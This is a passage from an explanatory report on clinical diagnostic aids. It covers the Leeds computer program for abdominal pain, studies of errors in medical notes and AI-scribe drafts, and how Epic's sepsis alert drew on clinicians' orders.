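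Later stages of care improved too. The surgical team's accuracy after tests and consultation rose from 57.9% to 74.2%. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, and the number of operations in which surgeons found nothing needing emergency surgery fell by almost half. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

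Part of the rise in initial accuracy may come from the scoring, because Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error and far fewer doctors left the diagnosis blank during the test period. A doctor who has to commit to an answer will sometimes be right without knowing any more. But wrong firm diagnoses also fell, from 44.0% of cases to 31.3%, so the doctors were not merely guessing more often.

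A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes at the hospitals over the same years. Adams and colleagues checked that the two groups of patients were similar in age, sex, diagnosis and rate of arrival, and accuracy rose in every hospital that had a baseline. A change in the patients is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison does not show which part of the system helped.

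### Separating the form from the computer

In four of the centres, the researchers divided 112 doctors into four groups. One group used only the form, one used the form and the computer, one used the form and received reports on how accurate their diagnoses had been, and one had all three.

| Support for the doctor | Initial accuracy | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline period) | 45.7% | – |
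| Form | 56.7% | 11.0 points |
| Form and computer | 64.8% | 19.1 points |
| Form, computer and feedback | 68% or more in every hospital | at least 22.3 points |

Doctors who used only the paper form improved by 11.0 points, about 58% of the 19.1-point gain among doctors who used both the form and the computer. The computer added the other 8.1 points. Adams and colleagues also ran a regression analysis, which estimates the effect of each kind of support while allowing for the others, and found that forms and computers contributed about equally.

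The doctors in the forms-only group made better diagnoses without an adviser, so their gain cannot have come from giving a computer better data. Hasman thinks this was probably because doctors gathered more of the relevant facts when they had the form. A junior doctor who sees a line on the form for a clinical sign will probably look for it, and will have the answer on the page when making the diagnosis. Writing everything down in the same order may also make a pattern easier to see. The study cannot show whether the gain came from better examination or clearer thinking, because nobody compared what doctors asked and looked for with and without the form.

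The study also didn't test the program on what doctors would have written down without the form, which is the comparison most relevant to AI advisers. The program could only work with the form's questions. The 11 points therefore measure how much a doctor gains from more complete information, and we don't know whether the program gained as much.

The 11 points may also overstate the form's contribution, because the two gains in the table rest on different kinds of comparison. To measure what the computer added, the researchers could compare groups of doctors who were all in the study and all filling in forms. They had no group in the study without forms, so they had to measure the form's effect against an earlier period, when doctors had less reason to feel that someone was watching their diagnoses. People often do better work when they know they are in a study, which researchers call the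 Hawthorne effect. Adams and colleagues held that the staggered design in these four centres corrected for it. If it did so only partly, some of the gain credited to the form came from the Hawthorne effect.

The groups were also small, at about 28 doctors each (112 across four groups), so a few strong or weak doctors could shift an average by several points, however many patients they saw. The computer's 8.1 points could be too low, because across the whole study doctors or assistants obtained the program's answer immediately in only about three quarters of the cases where they could have. The figure could also be too high, because doctors who knew that the form was going into a computer may have filled it in more carefully, and any resulting gain would be included in the 8.1 points.

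Adams and colleagues thought it would be "facile" to credit the computer with all of the improvement. They argued that the whole package had created a climate in which inexperienced doctors wanted to do the work correctly.

### Later tests of forms

*Acute abdominal pain* (1987) reports a small British trial that supports the same conclusion. Junior doctors correctly diagnosed 51% of 70 patients without a structured form and 69% of 65 patients with one. Medical students in their first clinical year, with no surgical training, correctly diagnosed 69.5% of 46 patients using the form and the computer. With so few patients, the exact figures mean little, but the students' result suggests that a beginner can collect the facts the program needs if the form specifies them closely enough.

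De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991), in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, compared three kinds of help for doctors across 12,506 patients at Whipps Cross Hospital in London and Airedale General Hospital in West Yorkshire: forms alone, forms with the computer's advice on each patient, and forms with earlier practice on a computer teaching package. Doctors did better with any of the three than without help. Those with forms and the computer's advice did better than those with forms alone, which supports the 8-point gain in the earlier study. But doctors who used forms and had practised on the teaching package did at least as well as those who got the advice. The benefit of the advice may therefore have come from something doctors could learn in advance, without anyone entering each patient's details.

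Another analysis, from 1992, covered 5,193 patients. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) treats it as a randomised trial with four groups of doctors. It was the only study of effects on patients that met the review's standards. The review counts paper checklists as decision tools. Doctors without any tool admitted 42.8% of patients to hospital, compared with between 34.2% and 38.5% in the three groups that had some combination of tools. The rates of burst appendixes and unnecessary operations did not clearly differ between the groups, although both had fallen by about half in the eight-centre study.

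Most of these patients seem to have also been in the eight-centre study. Whipps Cross contributed 5,194 patients to that study and admitted 42.8% of those seen before the system arrived, exactly the figure for doctors without a tool in the 1992 analysis. If the match is not a coincidence, the group without a tool came from that earlier baseline period, and only the comparison among the other three groups could have been randomised. The 1992 analysis would then be a closer look at one hospital rather than independent confirmation of the eight-centre results. It would also have included fewer cases of appendicitis than the full study, making a real change in the number of burst appendixes harder to detect.

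The clearest evidence against forms comes from Sweden. Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson (2015), in *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance*, recorded the first diagnoses of 790 patients at Mora Hospital over a year, then introduced a detailed form for history, symptoms, signs and laboratory results. Doctors were right about 58% of patients before the form was introduced and 54% of 3,073 patients over roughly the next three years.

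Laurell and colleagues suggest that the simpler baseline form may have improved diagnosis, leaving less for the detailed one to add. Doctors in Mora also got no teaching or feedback, unlike those in some of the British trials. They could choose among 30 diagnoses, but accuracy was still 54% when these were grouped into ten, as in an earlier Danish study, so the longer list does not explain the result. Doctors may also have treated the schedule as paperwork. They had to complete it before the patient left the emergency department, and a doctor who fills in a form after deciding gets no prompts from it. Secretaries later found 523 eligible patients missing from the register.

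Accuracy in Mora rose from 51% in the first year of the detailed schedule to 57% in the last, which was still no better than the baseline. In *Structured data collection improves the diagnosis of acute appendicitis* (1998), Lende, Nysted and colleagues followed 1,764 patients with suspected appendicitis and reached the opposite conclusion. On balance the evidence favours forms, at least for junior doctors who start with low accuracy and use the form while examining the patient. The size of the benefit is much less certain than the 11-point gain in the eight-centre study suggests.

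### What happened when the program moved

The program never again came close to its first result in Leeds.

| Where | Patients | Program correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Leeds unit, 1971 | 304 | 91.8% | 79.6% (most senior doctor) |
| Eight centres, reported 1986 | 5,739 | 68.2% | 65.3% (first doctor, whole test period) |
| Three Scottish hospitals, reported 1989 | 6,962 | 48–59% | 65% |

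Sutton (1989) reported the Scottish figures in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* and also tried an amended version that reached 56% to 62%. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' rule had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. The figures don't support a conclusion that strong, because a program less accurate than a doctor can still be worth consulting if it makes different mistakes. In the eight-centre study, doctors with a computer did better than those with only a form.

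Worse input may explain at least part of the decline, since the method of calculation stayed the same. Adams and colleagues offered one such explanation, that registrars had collected the facts in Leeds, whereas most of the doctors in the later study were more junior. According to Hasman, doctors in different places also understood the terms on the form differently. Suppose that Leeds doctors recorded "guarding", a tightening of the muscles over a painful area, only when it was marked, and doctors elsewhere recorded any tensing at all. The second group's honest entries would still distort the program's calculations, because its factors came from patients with more severe signs. Hasman thought that the program could become dangerous in such circumstances and that doctors needed training before they used it in a new hospital.

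But some of the decline is unrelated to the facts about the individual patient. The mix of patients on whom the computer is used varies between hospitals, depending on whom family doctors refer and where in the building the computer stands. In the 1971 trial, where every patient had been admitted to a surgical ward, 49% had non-specific pain. In the emergency department at Whipps Cross, the figure was 67% even before the system arrived.

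In the 1971 trial, 85 patients had appendicitis and 149 had non-specific pain, so the odds of appendicitis against non-specific pain were about 0.57 to 1. If a patient's findings favour appendicitis by a factor of 3, the odds rise to about 1.7, a probability of 63%. In a hospital where appendicitis is half as common relative to non-specific pain, the same findings give odds of about 0.86, or 46%, and non-specific pain becomes the more likely diagnosis. A program using the trial's frequencies would still favour appendicitis there, because those frequencies would be wrong for that hospital, even if the doctor had entered every finding correctly.

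None of the trials measured these causes separately, but Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled studies of many decision tools for abdominal pain. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. The ratio was about eight times higher when researchers tested a tool where it had been developed than when they tested it at an independent centre. It was three times higher when developers tested their own tool than when outsiders did, so some of the early success may reflect who did the testing.

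Sutton, one of the program's harshest critics, accepted that patients had fared better in hospitals that introduced it. In a separate review, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), he criticized poor trial design and selective reporting, and attributed much of the benefit to structured data collection and some to feedback. He wanted future work to focus on those two and leave the computer aside. The program's builders agreed with him that structured data collection had helped, and disagreed mainly about how much the computer added.

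### Why few hospitals kept it

Airedale, a district hospital, used the program for years. Its doctors had reported good results before the eight-centre study, which was partly an attempt to repeat them, and a later trial there was published in 1991. Adams and colleagues found that their own results were closer to Airedale's than to the original ones from Leeds, so Airedale is a better guide than Leeds to what ordinary use could achieve.

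Seven health districts in north-west England introduced the program in 1987, but only two were still using it for routine care after 12 months. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993), which drew on interviews, attributes this mainly to consultants not backing the program, junior doctors disliking it, and too little clerical help. The eight-centre study had paid for clerical help in some hospitals, so a hospital that bought only the computer was getting a different system from theirs. A project assistant in the study, usually part-time, cost an average of £3,000 a year. Doctors in the study ran the computer themselves in 44.5% of the cases eligible for immediate advice, and an assistant ran it for them in another 29.6%.

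Entering a patient on the desktop version took about five minutes, which Hasman considered far too long for doctors who saw 15 to 20 patients a day. The program also covered only one complaint, and it became less accurate when its builders tried to add gynaecological and other conditions. By 2006 it was "scarcely used", according to *Decision tools in health care* (Liu, Wyatt and Altman, 2006). The larger review by Liu, Wyatt and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as a computer tool, though its assumptions give little confidence in the exact ratio.

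Hasman also points to doctors' overconfidence, which a faster computer would not have fixed. In a study of a different system, for treating fractures, junior doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses and treatment plans, although fewer than 60% of the diagnoses were correct. Doctors who feel that sure have no reason to consult a program. A form required for every patient can work even when doctors feel no doubt, but only if they complete it, and in the eight-centre study they failed to do so for more than a fifth of patients.

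## What medical records leave out or get wrong

The Leeds form listed the facts that doctors had to collect. In ordinary practice doctors decide what to write down, and an AI adviser connected to the electronic health record works from whatever they write. To find mistakes in the record, researchers have to observe the visit too. This is expensive and doctors often resist it, so there are few such studies and most are small.

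### Comparing the note with the visit

*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Michael Weiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020 study by Saul Weiner and others that probably came closest to observing doctors' normal behavior. Eight actors posed as patients, using four scripted cases, and secretly recorded their visits to 36 doctors. Across 105 visits, the doctors left 455 findings out of their notes and recorded 181 that never took place, or about six errors per visit. Ninety percent of the notes contained at least one error. The totals don't separate trivial errors from dangerous ones, and four scripts cannot represent all clinic patients.

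*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared the notes of nine emergency residents (licensed doctors still in specialist training) with what they did during 180 visits at two teaching hospitals. Observers noted which parts of the body each doctor examined, and audio recorders captured the conversation. The doctors thought the study was about how they spent their time. The researchers checked the physical examination section of each note and the "review of systems", a list of symptoms organised by body system. In the review, doctors typically documented 14 systems, but the recordings showed that they had discussed five. The researchers confirmed 38.5% of the systems documented in the review and 53.2% of those documented in the examination.

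The 38.5% figure depends partly on how the researchers interpreted a stock phrase. In 97 of 177 notes, the doctor had written that all other systems were negative, which the researchers took to mean all 14. When they ignored the phrase, the figure rose to 54.2%. Observers may also have missed examinations that only another doctor would notice. However, three more doctors withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose, and including them would have made the results worse if they were less accurate than the rest.

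Michael Weiner's team filmed 49 visits to 11 clinicians at five US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics, which treat former members of the armed forces. Issues that patients raised were less likely to appear in the clinician's note than issues that clinicians raised. For psychosocial issues, such as trouble affording food, 92% of notes covered what the clinician had raised and 45% covered what the patient had raised. For biomedical issues, the figures were 49% and 31%. The 92% may be too high, because each percentage is out of all 49 visits, including any in which the clinician raised no psychosocial issue and so had nothing to leave out. The team thought the sample was too small for tests of statistical significance. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an AI adviser that relies on such notes will get a picture of the visit weighted towards what the clinician raised.

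Medical notes may omit points that clinicians agree are important. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 bedside discussions on surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals. A senior doctor usually leads these rounds while an intern, a newly qualified doctor, writes the note. A senior clinician graded each point discussed, and others reviewed the grades. A point was major if leaving it out would probably have a serious effect on the patient's progress or delay their discharge. Of 1,230 major points, the interns recorded 67.6% correctly, omitted 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. One surgeon wanted to take out a urinary catheter, but the intern wrote that it was to stay in. Another patient said she still felt nauseous, but the intern wrote that she denied nausea. Everyone knew they were being filmed, so ordinary notes may be worse.

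### Errors that could change the advice

For an AI adviser, where the errors in a medical record are matters more than how many there are. Berdahl and colleagues checked whether doctors' notes were more accurate about the part of the body the patient had come in about. The table shows how many of the examinations in the notes were not confirmed by the observers.

| Reason for visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen, genitals and urinary tract |
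|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or breathlessness | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal, genital or urinary problem | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

When a patient had abdominal pain, doctors nearly always did the abdominal examination they documented, but they usually had not done the ear examination recorded in the same note. *How Often Does Doctor's Note Match What Happens in Exam Room?*, an interview about the study, reports that the researchers therefore considered harm "possible but rare."

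This is less reassuring if the record is going to an AI adviser. A second opinion is most valuable when the doctor has misjudged which part of the body is causing the symptoms, and these figures suggest that the record is least reliable in those cases. For example, gallbladder disease can feel like chest pain, but a third of the abdominal examinations recorded for patients with chest pain or breathlessness had no support.

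A false normal finding can also mislead an adviser more than no finding would, as in the earlier worked example. A doctor who writes "all other systems negative" records as absent every symptom they didn't ask about. The adviser then cannot tell a symptom the patient denied from one that nobody mentioned.

How much an adviser should infer from a record's silence depends on the fact in question. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* includes a comparison of medical records with audio recordings. Doctors who advised a patient to stop smoking recorded it 31% of the time, and those who measured blood pressure recorded it 83% of the time. When doctors had not done these things, the records correctly omitted them 99% and 93% of the time, respectively. By Peot and Shachter's method, silence about smoking advice multiplies the odds that the doctor gave it by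 0.69/0.99, or about 0.7, which is very weak evidence that the doctor didn't. Silence about blood pressure multiplies the odds that it was measured by 0.17/0.93, or about 0.18, which is fairly strong evidence that nobody measured it.

Some facts are in the record but not in the part that a program reads. *Specification, validation, and adherence of quality indicators* tested rules for the safe use of anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen, in people with knee arthritis. In a sample of 60 patients, a full reading of the charts found 26 who took these drugs, while the coded data showed only 19. The other seven had bought them without a prescription, which was recorded only in the visit notes, so a program using the coded data would have missed about a quarter of the users. The coded data also included just one of three peptic ulcers. They still identified 98% of the patients at raised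 risk of stomach and bowel complications, because age and other drugs also counted towards the risk.

Patients can catch some of the serious errors in their medical records. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of patients at three American health systems that let them read their notes online. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note, 21.1% said they had found a mistake, and 2.1% said they had found a very serious one. Among the 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes that were clear enough to classify, 27.5% mentioned a diagnosis, 14.0% a medication or allergy, and 6.5% a note about the wrong patient.

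Some of these mistakes had already influenced doctors. One patient's ductal carcinoma in situ, an early breast cancer that has not spread, appeared in a note as "disseminated cancer", and another doctor sent condolences. A different patient noticed that a summary listed two cancerous lymph nodes when the full report listed three. The doctor had read only the summary, and the correction changed the treatment. The true error rate could be higher or lower than the survey's estimate. Only 21.7% of the people invited took part, nobody checked their reports against the records, and patients cannot spot errors in results they have never seen.

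### Why notes are unreliable

American billing rules gave doctors a reason to write too much. In 1995 the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began tying payment to what doctors documented in their notes. Berdahl and colleagues want insurers to stop rewarding length, but their evidence about billing is indirect. They chose two hospitals partly to see whether different billing pressures led to different levels of inaccuracy, and the doctors behaved much the same at both. Billing also explains false entries better than omissions, since doctors don't earn more by leaving things out.

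Templates let doctors add the extra text with almost no effort. In the Veterans Affairs system, a doctor can insert a standard set of examination findings, or the problems, drugs and allergies already on file, and must then correct whatever is untrue or out of date. Nearly half of the notes in the 2024 study mentioned something reviewers could not find in the transcript, and Michael Weiner and colleagues think templates probably contributed. Templates can also remind doctors of things they would otherwise forget, as the Leeds form did. But the Leeds form started out blank, so an empty line showed that something was missing, and a template that is already filled in doesn't give that warning.

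Lack of time must play some part. The median visit in the emergency study lasted 6.6 minutes, which is hardly enough to ask about 14 body systems. But in the Veterans Affairs study, clinicians who finished their notes promptly did not write noticeably better ones, although a modest effect would be hard to detect with only 11 clinicians. On the Australian wards, accuracy on major points ranged from 35.5% to 88.9% between interns, and those with more experience did no better. The hospitals could presumably have improved their records a lot by finding out what the most accurate interns were doing.

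Doctors also save time by copying. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 estimate that 54% to 78% of the content of hospital records duplicates earlier notes. Copying preserves correct facts, but it also lets errors and outdated entries survive long after someone could have corrected them. Patients in the survey by Bell and colleagues complained about old text that crowded out current information. One, sober for six years, said that each new doctor read in the record that the patient drank socially. Others had repeatedly asked for corrections without success.

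The last cause, which is harder to call a mistake, is that doctors write notes for colleagues who share their training and can ask what they meant. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who writes that a cancer is unlikely to have returned. The doctor may never have suspected a recurrence, and may have added the remark only because the patient kept asking. Another doctor would probably understand this or could phone to check, but a language model may treat the remark as evidence that the first doctor is actively considering a recurrence.

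### Notes written by AI scribes

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note, which the doctor checks and signs. This could in principle prevent omissions that happen when doctors run short of time or forget parts of the visit before writing it up. The recording also includes whatever the patient brought up.

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. The consultations included 57 British ones between real doctors and actors, 45 simulated American ones, and 40 that the researchers had written themselves. This produced 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for errors, and two models from different companies then tried to refute each important one against the transcript, with a third settling disagreements. Of the 5,898 suspected errors that reached this stage, 618 survived. They came from 177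 notes, or 31.3% of the total. Many were repeats, and the researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors. These were the largest groups:

| Kind of failure | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medication | 111 | The patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | A patient with an inaudible name became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
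| Working diagnosis left out (one product only) | 53 | The doctor said it looked like gastroenteritis, and the note had the advice but no diagnosis |
| Invented dates | 44 | "Yesterday" became a calendar date |
| Examination that never happened | 42 | The note of a telephone consultation contained physical findings |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | A heart tracing that the patient still had to book appeared as completed |

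The invented aspirin allergy came from a consultation about chest pain. Doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, so an adviser that relied on the note could recommend withholding the drug. An invented date is usually less dangerous, though it could matter if the advice depended on how long a symptom had lasted.

None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which in many clinics would have supplied the patient's name and sex. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. The standard for what counts as an error makes a much bigger difference. For a fifth of the notes, the researchers asked one of the models to review the same suspected errors again, this time keeping any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Fox and colleagues say that neither figure is the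 true rate.

One of the researchers, a doctor, upheld 20 of 21 findings in a blind sample, and an independent doctor upheld all 12 in another. But the samples also included 13 possible errors that the study's strict process had rejected, and the doctors accepted all of those too. Either the process rejected many real errors or the doctors were too ready to agree. The researchers work for a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, though they did not use its products in the study.

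The strict standard also affects which kinds of error are counted. Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified findings, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. Proving that a dose is wrong is easier than proving that a missing fact belonged in the note, and the models verified only 6.1% of suspected omissions. So the low share doesn't show that these scribes rarely leave things out.

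Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis to rate some of the drafts that an AI scribe had written from their visits with real patients in the summer of 2024. Of 356 drafts, 18% had an accidental omission and 11.5% contained something made up. The doctors thought that 5.3% had an error that could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it. These doctors were volunteers judging notes on their own visits, and products have had two years to improve. Still, the 18% is close to the 15.4% of notes in which Fox and colleagues verified an omission.

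It is unclear whether AI scribes write worse notes than doctors do. Fox and colleagues had no doctors' notes for comparison, but they cite a study that compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers on five standard cases. Thirty raters, who did not know who had written each note, scored the human notes higher on every measure of quality. According to Awesome Capital (2026), a blog, the researchers acknowledged that the human note-takers were not working under real-world constraints. Doctors in a busy clinic might have written worse notes.

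### Whether scribes remove the human limit

An AI scribe writes the note, but someone still has to notice each fact and say it aloud. A researcher quoted by The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, points out that scribes miss examination findings that the doctor notices but does not mention. A doctor who feels a firm lump and says nothing while thinking about it has to remember to add it to the note later, much as they would without a scribe.

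*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) examined why facts were missing from AI-drafted notes on 3,000 real conversations. About a third of the missing facts (32.9%), such as doses and past history, existed only in the electronic health record. Another 14.9% were in the transcript, but the drafting model had omitted them. A language model assigned these causes, so the percentages are approximate, but they suggest that a better drafting model would recover only a minority of the missing facts. Giving the model access to the health record would help with the facts found only there, but would also bring in any old errors the record contained.

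Having someone else write the record did not clearly make it more accurate either. Human scribes assisted at one of the hospitals that Berdahl and colleagues studied. Observation confirmed 53.6% of documented examinations in visits with a scribe and 52.8% in visits without one, but the study was too small to detect a modest difference.

AI scribes usually work without a transcriptionist, so more depends on the doctor's final check, and experience with dictation suggests that this check may be weak. In 217 notes that American doctors dictated in 2016, speech-recognition software made 7.4 errors per 100 words. Professional transcriptionists cut this to 0.4. The doctors' own review before signing reduced it only to 0.3, though the transcriptionists had left them fewer errors to find. Of the signed notes, 42.4% still contained an error, although few of the errors were clinically significant.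 Automated checkers are also poor at detecting omissions, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found.

At Davis, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in the drafts and left 14.9% of drafts unchanged. Some of those were no doubt correct. Nobody has yet measured how many of the errors in the 2026 census a doctor would have caught before signing.

Scribes seem to change how the note depends on people more than they reduce that dependence. The note depends less on what the doctor remembers and has time to type, and more on what people say aloud and how carefully the doctor reads the draft. This could still improve records, particularly by capturing concerns that the patient raises but the doctor would not have written down. Repeating the Veterans Affairs study with and without a scribe would be a fairly easy way to test this.

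### From errors in the record to errors in advice

These studies measure errors and omissions in medical records, but none shows how often they led an AI adviser to give worse advice. The error rates can't be converted directly into rates of bad advice, because many false entries concern parts of the body unrelated to the patient's problem, and other facts can make up for a missing one, as they did for the arthritis patients at risk of complications. But a single wrong allergy entry can change a prescription.

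Errors in medical records can also spread before any adviser uses them. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026), a letter to a medical journal, describes how this could happen. If an AI scribe leaves a patient's breathlessness out of a note, the next doctor may not know that anyone discussed it. A wrong dose in the note may be repeated in the next medication list. Sorin and Klang want researchers to follow errors after the doctor signs the note and find out whether they affected care.

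The closest thing to such a study is an experiment by Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, which tested how AI-written text in a record affects another language model that reads it. They added text to the hospital records of 300 patients, which were written before doctors had language models. Language models then summarised each patient's stay.

In one test, researchers added AI summaries of earlier notes to the records. The models then summarized the records slightly worse than when the researchers added the same amount of text copied from earlier notes, which did little harm. The effect appeared in all seven models, but it was only about half as large as the variation between one model's repeated attempts at the same summary.

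In the other test, the researchers had a model insert a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the record, worded as a possibility. When the diagnosis was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, it appeared in 24.6% of the main model's summaries, almost always still as a possibility. A doctor on the team reviewed 24 cases and judged that the record did not support the inserted diagnosis in 14 of them. Seven of those 14 diagnoses reached the summary, and the doctor thought five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

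The usual measures of summary quality did not detect the inserted diagnoses. This weakens the reassuring result about copied text, because the same measures could also have missed a single outdated drug or allergy that someone had copied forward. The experiment also tested summaries rather than advice based on them. Because the researchers planted the diagnoses themselves, it cannot show how often AI-written notes contain such errors in real hospitals.

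## The Epic sepsis alert and the traces of doctors' decisions in data

An AI adviser can avoid many of the errors in written notes by using data from laboratories and monitors. But a test result is in the record only because someone ordered the test, and the order is a clue to what that person was thinking. This became a problem for a widely used sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, whose record software serves 54% of American patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

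### What the alert calculated

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so doctors miss cases.

Epic's first sepsis model used 50 variables, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. These included vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses and medication orders. Each variable had a fixed weight, and every 15 or 20 minutes the model combined them into a score from 0 to 100. The score was meant to be the percentage chance that the patient would develop sepsis in the next six hours. Epic recommended alerting staff at a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

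Developers of such a model need past cases in which they know who had sepsis and when it began. Epic took the cases from billing records and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who tested the model, objected that it had learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. He pointed out that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis.

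### Two tests at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the alert on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, and the alert missed 1,709 of these cases (67%). It fired in 6,971 stays, and in 88% of those the patient did not have sepsis.

The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Singh attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis and its onset, rather than to a miscalculation by Epic. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the study had ignored the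 tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model.

Of the 843 patients the alert caught, all but 183 were already getting timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how much of the model's accuracy came from scores it produced after doctors already suspected sepsis. The study used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. It treated four kinds of order as signs of suspicion: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (which looks for bacteria in the blood) and a lactate test (which can show that organs are short of oxygen). In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal definition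 of sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the definition and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient in the hospital. The AUC also depended on the type of order. It was 0.61 when Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the doctor ordered fluids, but 0.53 when they counted only scores from before the doctor ordered a blood culture.

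Some of this fall occurs because the model has less data early in a stay, whatever doctors suspect. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the first sign of suspicion and 79 on meeting the definition. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographic details and past visits. Its AUC also fell between the second and third rows, by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's fell by 0.15, so perhaps 0.06 of that drop came from its use of doctors' decisions.

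The scoring method may also have made both models look worse. Kamran and colleagues judged each patient by the highest score before the cutoff. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the definition after a median of 5 hours, so many patients without sepsis had far more chances to get a high score. This could help explain why an AUC was below 0.5. The study is good evidence that the first model gave Michigan's doctors little warning they didn't already have, but weaker evidence that its scores mainly reflected the doctors' own decisions.

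### What an order reveals

A blood culture can take days to confirm an infection, but the order appears in the record at once. The order is a sign that a doctor suspects an infection, even if nobody has written that down. A model can learn that patients with a culture order often turn out to have sepsis, and raise its score before the laboratory has found anything.

The absence of an order is informative too. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023) reports that in its main group of 1,164 emergency patients in Boston, doctors ordered no lactate test for 51% of the patients without sepsis and 1% of those with it. For a program that uses data from the whole visit, a missing lactate test therefore multiplies the odds of sepsis by 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02. A missing test should count for much less one hour into the visit, when 29% of the patients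 with sepsis and 70% of the others still had no test, because the factor is then about 0.4.

Even 0.4 is too low for a patient still in the waiting room. A missing lactate test is evidence against sepsis only if a doctor has examined the patient and seen no need for the test. A program that doesn't distinguish the two cases will rate the unexamined patient as low risk, and a doctor who sees the low score may put off the tests that would have corrected it. Prasad and colleagues call this an "awareness deadlock", in which the doctor and the program reinforce each other's failure to detect the disease. They present it as a theoretical risk and didn't look for actual cases, but they cite a review of 107 clinical prediction models, none of which had accounted for the fact that doctors choose whom to test.

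Orders for many other laboratory tests carry information too, as Agniel, Kohane and Weber found in *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018). They studied 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006. For 233 of 272 tests, merely having had the test was associated with three-year survival, after allowing for age, sex and race. Most of these tests were associated with a higher risk of death, but 22, including cholesterol and others common at routine check-ups, were associated with a lower one.

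They then compared how well each test's result and its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the last such test) predicted survival. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of the 174 tests where either one helped. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later. Among patients tested at 4 pm, 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count were alive three years later. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who seem well.

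Doctors' intuition explains only part of this. Patients tested at 4 am are much more likely to be staying in hospital, which accounts for some of the difference in survival, and some blood values vary naturally over the day. Agniel and colleagues also used deliberately simple models that each included one kind of test. A program with hundreds of variables would probably depend less on the time of the test.

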